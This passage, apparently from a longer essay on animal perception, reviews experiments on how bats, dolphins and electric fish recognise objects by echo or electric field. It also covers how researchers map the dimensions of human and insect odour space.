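To test whether bats recognize this pattern or just respond to a strong echo, the researchers replaced some petals with plastic copies and others with "triple mirrors", three triangles joined like the inside corner of a box. A triple mirror also returns a strong echo over a wide range of angles, but with almost no change in its frequencies. Bats inspected the mirrors often, but during the first two nights they burst fewer flowers with mirrors than with copies. The difference then disappeared, probably because the bats had learned that the mirrors also led to nectar.

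In the laboratory, three bats learned to choose the plastic petal over the mirror in complete darkness. By the end, one chose correctly 79% of the time and the other two more than 90%. Bats that started towards the wrong object turned away 15–50 centimetres before reaching it, so bats probably recognize such small shapes only at close range.

*Finding flowers in the dark* describes another vine, *Marcgravia evenia*, which has a dish-shaped leaf above its flowers that attracts bats with a conspicuous echo. Ralph Simon and colleagues reported in 2011 that the leaf's echo, unlike that of the *Mucuna* petal, stays much the same from different directions. Bats in their experiments found a feeder in about half the time when it had such a leaf. According to *An ultrasound-absorbing inflorescence zone enhances echo-acoustic contrast of bat-pollinated cactus flowers* (2023), some cacti have an area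 around their flowers that absorbs ultrasound, so the flowers' echoes stand out against a quieter background.

These flowers have clearly evolved to be easy to find, so their good fit with bats doesn't show that the bats' hearing adapted to flowers. The same is true of bees and flower colours. Insects sitting on leaves are a better test of what echolocation can do, because they gain nothing by standing out. The common big-eared bat finds silent, motionless insects in dense vegetation by echo alone, a strategy that *A robotic model of efficient prey finding in the gleaning bat* (2026) calls rare among echolocating bats.

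### Recognizing an object at another size or place

Doubling the size of a hollow shape doubles the delays between its echoes and halves the notch frequencies, so the large and small versions sound different. Dagmar von Helversen showed in 2004 that nectar bats that had learned to distinguish hollow forms with different curves, such as a hemisphere and a paraboloid, still generalized the distinction to other sizes.

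Von Helversen thought the bats might recognize a shape by how its echo changes as they fly past. Firzlaff and colleagues (2007), in *Object-Oriented Echo Perception and Cortical Representation in Echolocating Bats*, found that bats don't always need these changes. They presented another species, the pale spear-nosed bat, with virtual objects whose echoes stayed the same wherever the bat was. The bats spontaneously treated larger and smaller versions of an object they had learned as the same object. Some neurons in their auditory cortex also responded to a particular object regardless of its size.

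These bats seem to perceive different sizes of the same shape as similar, as people often do by sight. This is some evidence for shared structure, because two different senses lead to a similar grouping. The grouping could also reflect local tuning, since a bat needs to recognize both large and small flowers of the same kind.

Changing an object's location can matter more to a bat than changing its size. Stich and Winter (2006), in *Lack of generalization of object discrimination*, trained nine nectar bats in their cages to choose a perforated golf ball over a triple mirror. The bats then alternated between their cages and the surrounding room, where a second pair of feeders had the same two objects. They averaged 85% correct in their cages but about 50% in their first session in the room, no better than guessing.

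The bats could still hear the difference, because they continued to choose correctly in their cages. Stich and Winter suggest that they were relying on location instead. Flowers stay put, so remembering their locations is a good way to find nectar. The bats first had to learn that location was useless at the cage feeders, and may have had to learn this again in the room. Wild bats must generalize between *Mucuna* flowers in different places, or they would have to learn each flower separately.

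Egyptian fruit bats also rely heavily on location in the dark. In *Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing* (2025), researchers trained bats to land on a perch and then moved it 15 centimetres. In the dark, bats that had first done the task in the light landed on the moved perch in only half of the trials and aimed their sonar at its new position in 5%. A bat's failure to respond to a familiar object in a new place is therefore weak evidence that the object seems different to it.

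### Sorting plants by echo

A tree has thousands of leaves at different distances and angles, so its echo is a jumble of reflections. In *Plant Classification from Bat-Like Echolocation Signals*, Yovel, Franz and colleagues (2008) aimed bat-like calls at plants, recorded the echoes, and trained a computer program to identify the plants. It could do so from a single echo, using only features of the sound that bats can also hear.

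A program's success shows that the echoes contain the information, but not that bats use it. Yovel and colleagues mention unpublished evidence that Natterer's bats can learn to distinguish conifers from broad-leaved trees. People can see this difference too, because leaf arrangement affects both how a tree looks and how it reflects sound.

Echoes from different plant species differ subtly. Yovel, Stilz and colleagues (2009), in *What a Plant Sounds Like*, found that the echoes of all the species they examined had a similar statistical pattern, which they could reproduce with a simple model of randomly scattered reflecting points. A classifier may therefore need fine details of the echo to separate two species that a person could tell apart at a glance.

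Bats can also learn what places sound like. In *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats* (2024), researchers moved wild Kuhl's pipistrelles away from their roost and interfered with their other senses. The bats could work out where they were and navigate for several kilometres using only echolocation, though they did better when they could also see.

Dolphins may also be able to tell fish species apart by echo. *How Can Dolphins Recognize Fish According to Their Echoes?* (Yovel and Au, 2010) reports that computer programs could classify fish species from echoes of dolphin-like clicks. This fits the shared structure view because it suggests that some groupings people make by sight can also be made by echo. The results don't show how strongly an animal weighs the differences between species.

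### From echo to sight in fruit bats

Cross-modal recognition is the ability to recognize through one sense an object learned only through another. Some electric fish can do this. In *Integrating vision and echolocation for navigation and perception in bats*, Danilovich and Yovel (2019) tested it in Egyptian fruit bats, which have large eyes and echolocate with clicks.

Fruit bats learned to tell a triangular object from a cylinder in the light, where they could use both sight and echolocation. In complete darkness they could no longer tell them apart, so they had apparently learned the shapes by sight alone. In another experiment, bats learned to classify objects by echo and could then recognize them by sight. For the visual test, the researchers put the objects in plastic containers to block the echoes, according to The Times of Israel's *Fruit bats can transform echoes into vision, study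 shows*.

The bats therefore transferred what they had learned from echo to sight, but not from sight to echo. However, the two tests used different objects, and the triangle and cylinder may have been too hard to distinguish by echo, in which case remembering how they looked would not have helped. A fairer comparison would use the same objects in both directions, after checking that bats could learn to tell them apart with each sense separately.

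Bats might normally have little need to learn shapes by echo when they can see them. Boonman, Bar-On and colleagues (2013), in *It's not black or white*, compared the range of vision and echolocation in two insect-eating species. Echolocation was better for detecting small insects, even in moderate light, while vision was better for distant parts of the landscape. Leibniz-IZW's *More than echolocation* (2025) reports that wild bats caught insects faster in the light by combining sight with echoes.

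### Matching objects across senses in dolphins

The best-known cross-modal experiments began with a dolphin named Elele in Hawaii. Adam Pack and Louis Herman built objects from plastic pipes and fittings. An assistant held one in the air, where Elele could see it but not use sonar on it. Elele then had to find the matching object underwater, inside a black box that let in sound but not light, according to Discover's *Seeing With Sonar*. In other trials, Elele first examined an object in the box by sonar and then chose its match by sight.

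Pack and Herman, in *Dolphins can immediately recognize complex shapes across the senses*, report that a dolphin named Elele could spontaneously recognize an object's shape across echolocation and sight. She often succeeded on the first trial, before rewards could have taught her which echo went with which sight. The researchers later added a paddle that meant "no match". Elele used it correctly when the matching object was missing, so she wasn't just choosing the object most like the sample.

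Altonn (2002), in *Dolphins' sonar found to rival eyesight*, reported Herman's conclusion that dolphins can "see" through sound. Harley and DeLong are more cautious. When Elele had not previously matched the objects within one sense, she did better than chance with only two of four pairs. She might also have matched the objects by a particular angle or the amount of material in one part, rather than by their whole shape.

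### Shared features or learned associations

A dolphin could match an echo with a sight without perceiving any similarity between them, just as people learn that a certain smell goes with a rose even though the smell doesn't resemble the flower's appearance. In 2003, Heidi Harley and colleagues published an experiment designed to distinguish this kind of association from recognition of shared features.

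A dolphin named Toby examined an object by either sight or echolocation, then used the other sense to choose from three objects. The researchers used 18 sets of three unfamiliar pieces of junk. They usually rewarded Toby for choosing the same object, but in six sets they rewarded him for choosing a different one. For example, after examining a corkscrew he got a fish only for choosing a pumpkin, and vice versa.

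Harley, Fellner and Stamper (2010), in *Cognitive Research with Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) at Disney's The Seas*, report that Toby chose the identical object in 498 of 672 trials (74%) with the mismatched pairs. He chose the rewarded object in only 90 trials (13%), hardly more often than the third object, which he chose in the other 84. If he had merely learned associations from rewards, he should have learned to choose the pumpkin about as easily as he learned to match identical objects.

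Toby had years of practice at matching identical objects, which may explain why he ignored the rewards. But he couldn't have kept matching them unless he could tell which objects were identical. The researchers never let him see and echolocate an object at the same time, so he couldn't have learned to link its appearance with its echoes that way. This is strong evidence that he perceived some of the same features through both senses.

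His accuracy still depended on which sense came first. Harley and DeLong give the averages across all 18 sets, where guessing would be right 33% of the time:

| Sense used to examine the sample | Sense used to choose | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Echolocation | Echolocation | 93% |
| Vision | Vision | 82% |
| Echolocation | Vision | 79% |
| Vision | Echolocation | 65% |

Toby always did the cross-modal tests first, so practice may have raised his scores for matching within one sense. Practice can't explain the gap between the two cross-modal directions (79% and 65%), because each direction came first in half of the sets. BJ showed a similar gap. Harley and DeLong suggest that a feature that stands out in one sense may be faint or missing in the other. For instance, if a dolphin remembers an object mainly by its colour, that memory won't help it choose by echo.

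Pack and Herman found no such gap with Elele. Their objects differed mainly in shape, while Toby's also differed in material, size and texture, but it is unclear why the results conflict.

### Do dolphins form pictures from echoes?

An animal can perceive features that objects share without forming a picture of each whole object. A dolphin's sonar beam is about 10 degrees wide, so it covers about 17 centimetres at 1 metre. To form a picture of a larger object, the dolphin would have to remember and combine echoes from different parts.

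Harley, Fellner and Losch (2013), in *Dolphin Echolocation Is Not Seeing with Sound*, tested whether a dolphin could recognize shape when little else differed. They built the three objects in each set from the same plastic parts, arranged differently. Using echolocation alone, the dolphin chose correctly 45% of the time across 12 sets, compared with 67% by sight and 33% expected from guessing. It scored 81% by echolocation with junk objects, so it was generally good at echolocation but poor at using it to tell arrangements apart.

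Wei and colleagues instead kept the shapes the same and changed the material. A dolphin named Ginsan examined an object by echo and then chose the matching shape by sight. He was right 92.7% of the time with air-filled pipes and 88.5% with pipes wrapped in foam, but only 62.5% with water-filled pipes and 58.3% with rows of foam balls. He had two objects to choose from, so guessing would have scored 50%.

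The material shouldn't have mattered so much if Ginsan could form a clear picture of any object. A computer simulation suggested that water-filled pipes return very faint echoes, so they are a weak test of this. A person might also fail to recognize a shape in dim light. The foam balls returned much more sound but scattered it in many directions, which probably made the shape hard to work out. The simulation was two-dimensional and only one dolphin did the test with all four materials, so these explanations are tentative.

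Researchers do not yet know which features of an echo dolphins use. Harley and DeLong describe an experiment in which people listened to slowed-down echoes from objects that a dolphin had tried to tell apart. The people did at least as well as the dolphin. By comparing the people's mistakes with the dolphin's, the researchers inferred that the dolphin paid little attention to overall loudness and more to how the echoes changed as the object turned.

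### What transfer says about a common representation

*The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals* argues that a dolphin must represent objects in a way that lets it recognize them through either sense. The experiments with Elele and Toby support this, but the two senses could share only a small part of that representation. If one object is long, another is round and the third has many branches, a dolphin can match all three by noticing one feature of each, without knowing their full shapes.

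Transfer also doesn't show that dolphins find the same objects similar by sight and by echo. If a dolphin used one complete representation for both senses, it should tend to confuse the same objects in each. BJ didn't show this pattern with the cylinders, and objects made of the same parts were much harder to distinguish by echo than by sight. The dolphins may still have a common representation that each sense fills in only partly, just as a person can feel the general shape of a glass but not the picture printed on it.

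Confusion maps could test more directly whether dolphins use a common representation for sight and echo. Tomonaga and colleagues found similar visual maps for dolphins and chimpanzees using nine shapes made of plastic tubing, which dolphins could also examine underwater by echo. An echo map that resembled the visual one would be better evidence for a common representation than successful matching alone. If the maps differed but the dolphins could still match the shapes across senses, they would probably be relying on a few shared features.

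## Objects perceived by electric fields in fish

Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field around their bodies and sensing how objects change it. Biologists call this active electrolocation. As in echolocation, the animal makes the signal itself, but the fish doesn't wait for an echo, because the field already surrounds the object. Most of the experiments use the elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*. According to the University of Bonn's *Small brain* (2016), it hunts insect larvae at dawn and dusk in West African rivers. The fish can also see, so researchers can again compare two senses in one animal.

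### The electric image

An organ in the fish's tail produces electric pulses of less than 1 volt, and thousands of receptors in the skin detect the voltage (*Information Is Where You Find It*). Each pulse lasts about 400 microseconds, and a resting fish produces 3–8 pulses a second, though the rate can rise to 100 (*The Schnauzenorgan-response of Gnathonemus petersii*).

Metal conducts electricity better than water does, so a metal object near the fish increases the current through the nearest skin, while a plastic object reduces it. The pattern of change across the skin is the object's electric image. It usually has a central region surrounded by a rim where the change is in the opposite direction. *Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration* compares this shape to a Mexican hat.

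Electric fish have nothing like an eye's lens to focus this image. Each part of an object affects a wide patch of skin, and the patches overlap, so the image is always blurred.

A simple model shows how the blur grows with distance. If a small sphere sits in an even field next to flat skin, the change in current is roughly:

*ΔI = ka³(2d² − x²) / r⁵*

Here *a* is the sphere's radius, *d* is the distance from its centre to the nearest point on the skin, *x* is the distance along the skin from that point, and *r* is the distance from the sphere's centre to the skin at *x*. The factor *k* depends on the field and the sphere's material. The change is largest at *x* = 0, where it is 2*ka³*/*d³*, and it reverses at *x* = 1.4*d*, where the rim begins. Doubling *d* therefore makes the central region twice as wide and cuts the peak to an eighth.

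Real images fade even faster, because the fish's own field also weakens with distance. *Spatial Acuity and Prey Detection in Weakly Electric Fish* puts the range of this sense at about one body length, and at much less for small prey.

### How fish judge distance

The height of the peak is a poor guide to distance. In the model, a sphere twice as large and twice as far away produces the same peak. The fish can get around this by also using the steepest slope of the image, which is how quickly the current changes from one bit of skin to the next. For the sphere, the steepest slope is about 2.7*ka³*/*d⁴*, so dividing it by the peak gives:

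*slope / peak ≈ 1.4 / d*

Size and material cancel out of the ratio, which is about 0.7 per centimetre for a sphere centred 2 centimetres away and half that for one centred 4 centimetres away.

Gerhard von der Emde and colleagues tested this idea in 1998 by measuring the images of real objects. They found that only the ratio of slope to peak reliably indicated distance across different sizes, shapes and materials. The exception was spheres, whose ratios were always lower than those of other objects at the same distance. This may be because a sphere curves away from the fish's skin, while a cube has a flat face and edges close to the skin.

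If the fish use the ratio, they should judge spheres to be farther away than they are. The researchers trained fish (three, according to The Independent) to swim through whichever of two gates had the more distant object behind it. When they tested the fish with spheres, the fish made the predicted mistake. This is strong evidence that the fish use the ratio, because a fish that judged distance more accurately should not have made this mistake.

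### Electric colour

Objects also differ in how strongly they oppose a current (resistance) and how much charge they can store (capacitance). Stones have almost no capacitance, but living tissue has a noticeable amount because thin membranes separate the charged fluids inside and outside its cells.

A stone changes only the strength of the fish's electric pulse at the skin, while a larva also changes the pulse's shape, or waveform. Von der Emde reports in *Discrimination of objects through electrolocation* that three fish learned to tell capacitors from both insulators and conductors. They couldn't have done this just by choosing the stronger or weaker pulse, because insulators weaken the pulse and conductors strengthen it.

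The fish has two types of receptor for its own pulses. One responds to the pulse's amplitude, or strength, and the other responds to both amplitude and waveform. The brain could isolate the waveform by subtracting one signal from the other, much as opponent coding in colour vision compares signals from different types of receptor.

Gottwald, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Electric-Color Sensing in Weakly Electric Fish*, define an object's electric colour as the change in waveform divided by the change in amplitude:

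*electric colour = [(P/N)ₒ / (P/N)₀ − 1] / [Aₒ / A₀ − 1]*

*P* and *N* are the heights of the pulse's positive and negative peaks, and *A* is the height from one peak to the other. The subscript *o* marks measurements with the object present, and 0 marks those without it. Suppose a larva raises *A* by 10% and lowers *P*/*N* by 5%, which gives a ratio of −0.5. If the larva were further away, the changes might shrink to 2% and 1%, but the ratio would still be −0.5.

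Gottwald and colleagues measured how objects changed the waveform and amplitude of the electric signal next to the skin of an anaesthetized fish. When they plotted waveform against amplitude, the results fell along five lines, one each for fish, electric fish, water plants, midge larvae and other insect larvae. Objects on the same line had similar electric colours, meaning similar relationships between waveform and amplitude, even if they differed in size or distance.

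The researchers then tested whether fish use electric colour to find food. They first buried a midge larva, a plant stem or a metal rod in a box of sand. Three fish ate every larva they found, large or small, at depths of 1 or 5 millimetres, but rarely took the other objects. The fish might have smelled the larvae, so the researchers also offered five fish tiny electronic components and other artificial objects.

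| Object | Electric colour | Share of objects found that the fish took |
|---|---|---|
| Midge larva | Midge larva | 93–100% |
| Capacitor | Midge larva | 60–75% |
| Resistor with slight capacitance | Other insect larvae | 25–38% |
| Carbon or plastic particle | None | 0% |

The fish preferred the capacitors to the resistors, possibly because they eat mostly midge larvae in the wild. Capacitors don't smell like larvae, so this preference is good evidence that electric colour matters. Smell or the larva's own weak electric field may explain why real larvae did better.

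The animals that Gottwald and colleagues measured still had distinct electric colours after being killed, so electric colour is not simply a way to tell living things from dead ones, as popular accounts often describe it. The fish probably respond to the structure of the tissue, which can last for a while after death. Electric colour should work better for telling a larva from a pebble than for telling a live larva from one that has just died.

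### Mapping an electric similarity space

In *Perception of electric properties of objects in electrolocating weakly electric fish*, von der Emde and Ronacher (1994) used scaling to find out which electric properties seem alike to the fish. They built plastic tubes with carbon ends and connected the ends through resistors and capacitors. They could then change a tube's electric properties, but not its size or shape, by changing the circuit.

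Three fish learned to choose one object over another that produced the same amplitude but a different waveform. The researchers then offered pairs of new objects without a reward, at least 50 times per pair for each fish. They assumed that a fish would choose whichever object seemed more like the one it had learned to choose.

The fish noticed differences in amplitude as well as waveform, although amplitude had been useless during training. They also weighed the two kinds of difference against each other. For example, when one object differed from the trained one by 0.079 in *P*/*N* and another differed from it by about 39 millivolts in amplitude, the fish chose the two equally often, so these differences seemed about equally large to them.

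To find out how the differences combine, von der Emde and Ronacher fitted this rule:

*cʳ = aʳ + bʳ*

If *a* is the perceived difference between two objects that differ only in amplitude, and *b* is the perceived difference between two that differ only in waveform, then the perceived difference *c* when both change is given by *c*^*r* = *a*^*r* + *b*^*r*. When *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.4, *c* is 0.7 if *r* is 1, and 0.5 if *r* is 2, as with straight-line distances on a map. The best-fitting *r* was 0.98, close to 1, so the differences add up, as Backhaus and colleagues found for colour differences in bees. Human colour judgements usually fit an *r* of 2 better.

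Von der Emde and Ronacher suggest that differences add up when each dimension corresponds to a separate property of the world. This would support the shared structure view, but one experiment with three fish is weak evidence for a general rule about perception.

The map also doesn't predict everything the fish treat as alike. A feeding fish eats both large and small larvae, which have the same electric colour. Yet the two should be some distance apart on the map, because a large larva changes both amplitude and waveform more than a small one. The similarity space depends on the task, as it did for the bees that ignored brightness while feeding.

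### Recognizing shape

Elephantnose fish can recognize shapes from blurred electric images. Researchers in Bonn trained eight of them to choose between objects such as a metal pyramid and a cube, and all eight eventually chose correctly more than 85% of the time. Two of the fish still succeeded in infrared light, which they can't see. They also succeeded without touching the objects, when the researchers hid each one inside a cube of agar, a jelly that conducted electricity as well as the water did.

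These two fish also tended to choose the smaller object, so they might have been using size instead of shape. The researchers therefore replaced the pyramid and cube with wire outlines, which had almost no volume, and the fish still chose the pyramid. The two fish chose it about 81% and 72% of the time when the upright wires had gaps, but did little better than chance when the horizontal wires had gaps too. This suggests they had learned something about the outline.

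When the same two fish had to choose between their pyramid and a cone, they chose the pyramid only 55% and 46% of the time. The species can tell the two shapes apart, since another fish learned to do so after 19 days of training. The cone probably matched what the first two fish had learned as well as the pyramid did. Material could also outweigh training, since one of these two fish preferred a plastic pyramid to the metal one it had learned to choose.

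Edges may help electric fish recognize shapes at close range. Caputi, Aguilera and Pereira (2011) found in *Active Electric Imaging* that edges close to the skin add extra peaks to the electric image in South American species. The details blur and eventually disappear where the skin is sharply curved compared with the object.

Movement helps too, because it gives the fish a series of different images. In *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape*, six fish learned to pick a sausage-shaped aluminium block over a cube or a sphere. According to Scientific American, they chose correctly 93% of the time before the researchers narrowed the space in front of the objects. The fish needed to move their bodies to tell the shapes apart, so a single image apparently didn't give them enough information.

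### Combining electric sense and sight

In 2016, Sarah Schumacher and colleagues reported that elephantnose fish have cross-modal recognition, which researchers had previously found only in a few mammals, including dolphins. Ten fish learned to choose between a sphere and a cuboid for a food reward. Fish that had learned the objects by sight could recognize them by electric sense, and vice versa.

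The researchers tested sight alone by using objects with the same electric properties as the water, and the electric sense alone by using complete darkness. According to the University of Bonn, the fish relied on their electric sense for objects up to about 2 centimetres away and mainly on their eyes for more distant ones. This is consistent with how quickly electric images weaken and blur with distance.

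Like the dolphins, the fish could have matched the objects by noticing a single shared feature, such as the cuboid's greater length. *The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface* describes a region of the midbrain where maps of space from the two senses meet, which might help the fish connect the senses.

A follow-up experiment shows that the electric sense can strongly override sight. In *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*, Schumacher, Burt de Perera and von der Emde (2017) trained five fish to tell a metal sphere from a cross or a cuboid 1 centimetre behind a gate, using both senses. All five later chose correctly more than 93% of the time by electric sense alone. When they then saw red agar copies that their electric sense could not detect, two chose correctly 74% and 68% of the time, but the other three did no better than chance.

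The researchers cut the nerve connection to the electric organ in two of the three fish that had failed. The two fish then chose correctly by sight 80% and 82% of the time. They must already have known what the objects looked like, but they didn't use what they saw while their electric sense was working and detected nothing.

This effect also slowed learning. Fish with a working electric sense took an average of 31.5 days to learn the task by sight alone, while fish whose electric organ no longer worked took only 6. But the second group had only three fish.

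Two objects that a fish can easily tell apart by sight can therefore seem the same to it at close range. This probably causes little trouble in the wild, where few solid objects conduct electricity exactly as well as water. The fish also seem to use the two senses differently. Schumacher and colleagues found that fish using the electric sense recognized the unrewarded object by particular features, while fish using sight relied on its overall dimensions.

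### Sensing with another fish's pulses

An elephantnose fish can also use the pulses of other fish. Pedraja and Sawtell (2024), in *Collective sensing in electric fish*, modelled the fields around groups of fish. If one fish is near an object, its pulse creates an image of the object on the skin of a fish further away. In the model, this extended the range of the sense from one body length to up to three, according to Axios' *Electric fish exploit signals from their peers to hunt* (2024).

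The benefit of sensing together depends on where the fish are relative to each other. Scientific American describes groups in tanks lining up in straight or perpendicular formations, which the model suggested were good for sensing together. But Physics Today's *The fish that help each other sense the world* notes that the researchers can't be sure the fish gather for this reason. The extra images can also help a fish distinguish an object from noise, so a fish in a group may tell apart things that it would confuse alone. Repeating the similarity experiments with a second fish nearby would be useful.

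### What the electric sense shares with vision

Vision can also detect size, shape and distance, although from different physical signals. Electric colour has no visual equivalent. Carbon and plastic particles both lack it, and a capacitor has nearly the same electric colour as a midge larva, though the two look nothing alike.

A person would recognise most of the natural groups that electric colour distinguishes. Fish, water plants and insect larvae look different partly because their bodies are structured differently, and tissue structure also affects their electric properties. This is good evidence for the shared structure view, although it is unclear whether the groups would stay separate if researchers measured many more species. The preference for midge larvae fits local tuning better. The fish came from the wild, so the preference could be innate or learned.

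Weakly electric fish evolved separately in Africa and South America. *Fish Geometry and Electric Organ Discharge Determine Functional Organization* reports that capacitive objects also change the waveform at the skin of a South American species, in a way its receptor types could distinguish. If both lineages use this cue, they are better evidence for shared structure than bees and wasps, because they didn't inherit the sense from a common electric ancestor. But both hunt small prey at night, so similar tasks could have led them to the same solution.

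## Smell across species and odour maps learned by machines

Biologists can describe a light by its intensity at each wavelength, and an object near an electric fish by how it changes the amplitude and waveform of the fish's pulse. Nobody has found such a simple description for smells, which have no external scale comparable to wavelength or pitch (*Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, 2019). Chemists can measure a molecule's weight, shape and charge, but these are a poor guide to which molecules smell alike. In examples from *Hierarchies of smell* (2026), adding one carbon atom and its hydrogens sometimes leaves a smell unchanged and sometimes removes it. Molecules with unrelated structures can also smell almost identical.

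One way to map smells would be to give every molecule its own axis and plot each smell by how much of each molecule it contains. Koulakov, Enikolopov and Rinberg point out in *The structure of human olfactory space* (2009) that this space would be complete but far too large to describe what anyone smells. Several hundred thousand chemicals probably have a smell, and no nose has enough types of receptor to track each one separately.

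### Receptors in combination

Humans have about 350 types of smell receptor, rodents about 1,200 and fruit flies about 60 (Giaffar, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2024, *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space*). A receptor type usually responds to several odorants (molecules that smell), and an odorant usually activates several receptor types, so the brain has to identify a smell from the combination of receptor types it activates. For example, one alcohol activates about three receptor types in mice (Horio, Murata and colleagues, 2019, *Contribution of individual olfactory receptors to odor-induced attractive or aversive behavior*).

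If every odorant activated exactly three of an animal's *n* receptor types, the number of possible combinations would be:

*n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6*

This gives about 34,000 combinations for a fruit fly, 7 million for a human and 287 million for a mouse. Real odorants activate different numbers of receptors to different degrees, so the true number of patterns is much larger. But an animal's brain may treat many of these patterns as the same smell.

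The pattern also depends on concentration. Horio's alcohol attracts mice at low levels and repels them at higher ones. In *Perceptual constancy for an odor is acquired through changes* (2024), mice sniffed the odorant 2-heptanone and then lost interest. They stayed uninterested when the concentration rose 100-fold, but at 10,000-fold they investigated again, as if it were a new smell. Two concentrations of the same molecule can therefore smell different to a mouse.

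Qian, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* that insects and mammals evolved their smell receptors separately, and that the receptors work in different ways. If a bee and a mouse group odours alike, they can't have inherited the grouping through shared receptors, though bees and wasps may have inherited a shared grouping of colours that way.

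### How many dimensions human smell has

Researchers describe human colour vision as three-dimensional because people can match any colour by mixing three lights, but not two. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment with smells, so researchers have mostly estimated the number of dimensions from the words people use to describe them.

Many odour maps learned by machines rely on ratings that Andrew Dravnieks published in 1985. About 150 people smelled 144 odorants and judged whether each of 146 descriptions applied, such as "fruity", "sickening" or "warm". Each odorant is then a point in a space with 146 dimensions, and its position on the "fruity" axis is the percentage of people who called it fruity. Many of these axes are correlated, since people who call something "putrid" tend to call it "sickening" too.

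Koulakov, Kolterman and colleagues (2011), in *In search of the structure of human olfactory space*, noticed that the points seemed to lie near a curved sheet, and fitted this formula to them:

*p = A + B₁x₁ + B₂x₂ + C₁x₁² + C₂x₁x₂ + C₃x₂²*

Here *x₁* and *x₂* are an odorant's coordinates on the sheet, and *p* is its list of 146 predicted ratings. The other letters are lists of 146 numbers that are the same for every odorant. The sheet would be flat without the last three terms.

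A flexible enough surface will fit any set of points, so the researchers left out one odorant at a time, fitted the surface to the rest and measured how far the missing odorant was from the surface. By this test, two dimensions accounted for 51% of the variation in the ratings, and surfaces with up to ten dimensions accounted for 81%. The limited number of raters probably explains another 7%.

One direction on the sheet runs from "sickening" and "putrid" to "fragrant" and "sweet", so it seems to represent pleasantness. The other runs from "burnt" and "nutty" to "chemical" and "medicinal". Both are only loosely related to chemistry. An odorant's number of carbon atoms correlates at 0.50 with its position along the pleasantness direction. For the other direction, even the best combination of five molecular properties the researchers found reached only 0.47.

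Castro, Ramanathan and Chennubhotla (2013), in *Categorical Dimensions of Human Odor Descriptor Space Revealed by Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed the same ratings and came up with ten dimensions. They approximated the table of ratings as a product of two smaller tables:

*A ≈ WH*

*A* contains the ratings, with a row for each description and a column for each odorant. Each column of *W* is a basic quality made up of a few related descriptions, and *H* lists how much of each quality every odorant has. No number in *W* or *H* can be negative, so a smell can't have a negative amount of lemon that cancels something else out.

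The ten qualities are roughly fragrant, woody, fruity, sickening, chemical, minty, sweet, nutty, garlicky and lemony. Most odorants were strong in only one, so they formed clusters instead of spreading out smoothly. Castro and colleagues stopped at ten because adding more qualities improved the fit to the real ratings no more than it did to scrambled ratings. But predictions for data left out of the fitting kept improving up to about 25 qualities, and the researchers say several choices would be justifiable. With only two qualities, most odorants lay along a continuum resembling pleasantness, much as Koulakov and colleagues had found.

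In 2018, Yuansheng Zhou and colleagues calculated how often molecules occurred together in natural scents. According to Scientific American, they placed molecules that often occur together close to each other, which produced a saddle-shaped surface.

Mathematicians call this kind of geometry hyperbolic. On a flat sheet, a circle of radius *r* has a circumference of 2π*r*, so increasing the radius from 1 to 10 makes the circle ten times as long. On a standard hyperbolic surface, the circumference is 2π sinh *r*, and the same increase makes it about 9,400 times as long. This leaves room for a branching tree, which has 2 tips after splitting once and 1,024 after splitting ten times. A plant's metabolism branches similarly as it turns a few starting chemicals into many different products, which is why *Hyperbolic odorant mixtures as a basis for more efficient signaling* (2022) describes the geometry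 as a natural choice. In that study, the positions of flower scents in a three-dimensional hyperbolic space were strongly correlated with the flowers' nectar and pollen, so the map contains information that would be useful to a bee.

A map of which molecules occur together describes the world, so it is a similarity space only if some animal's judgements fit it too. Zhou and colleagues reported that a three-dimensional hyperbolic space also fitted human descriptions of smells. Taleb, Medbouhi and colleagues have since placed more human data in a hyperbolic space (*Towards Discovering the Hierarchy of the Olfactory Perceptual Space via Hyperbolic Embeddings*, 2025). People may group smells partly by which molecules they usually encounter together.

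### Why the counts disagree

The best-known warning about such numbers is Meister's *On the dimensionality of odor space* (2015). Meister was criticizing a 2014 estimate that humans can distinguish at least a trillion smells, but the criticism is also relevant to the maps described above.

The 2014 study made mixtures of 10, 20 or 30 odorants from a set of 128. Volunteers smelled three vials, two of which held the same mixture, and picked the odd one out. The researchers found how many ingredients had to differ before people could distinguish half of the pairs. They then calculated that more than a trillion mixtures could be at least that different from one another.

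The calculation assumes that all these mixtures smell different, but the experiment only showed that mixtures a certain distance apart often do. The same smell could recur many times across the space. Meister compares this to covering a desk with pennies so that no two touching pennies have the same colour, which takes only three colours however many pennies there are.

To show how badly the method can fail, Meister applied it to an imaginary microbe with only three responses to smells: "yum", "yuck" and "meh". The result was about 900 billion distinguishable smells. Applied to human colour vision, the method gave more than 10²⁷ colours, although experiments put the number at 1–2 million. Meister also showed that the volunteers' results would fit a model in which people can distinguish only ten smells. People can distinguish more than that, but the fit shows that the data could hardly narrow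 down the number.

Meister suggests that human smell has between 1 and 20 dimensions, far fewer than the number of receptor types. Part of the evidence is that mixtures of more than 20 varied odorants tend to smell alike even if they share no ingredients, much as mixtures of many coloured lights look white. A nose may need hundreds of receptor types just to detect faint traces of many different molecules. The bacterium *E. coli* has five types of chemical receptor but combines their signals into a single measure that determines how it moves.

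The choice of stimuli limits the dimensions that a map can have. If none of Dravnieks's 144 odorants had smelled of garlic, Castro and colleagues could not have found a garlicky quality. Nor can any analysis of the ratings find a quality that the 146 descriptions leave out. *Low-dimensional olfactory signatures of fruit ripening and fermentation* mapped only the 13 molecules that were present at all three levels of ripeness, and one reviewer objected that molecules found at only some levels might have given a different result.

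I would therefore not read much into the difference between two dimensions and ten. Two dimensions roughly summarise how people describe these odorants, and ten keep more detail. Neither number measures how many dimensions people use to tell smells apart. Finding that out would take discrimination experiments.

### Odour similarity in honeybees

Researchers have measured odour similarity more directly in honeybees, with a generalization test. A hungry bee sticks out its tongue when sugar water touches its antennae. If an odour repeatedly comes just before the sugar, the bee starts to stick out its tongue at the odour alone, and it may then do the same for other odours that seem similar.

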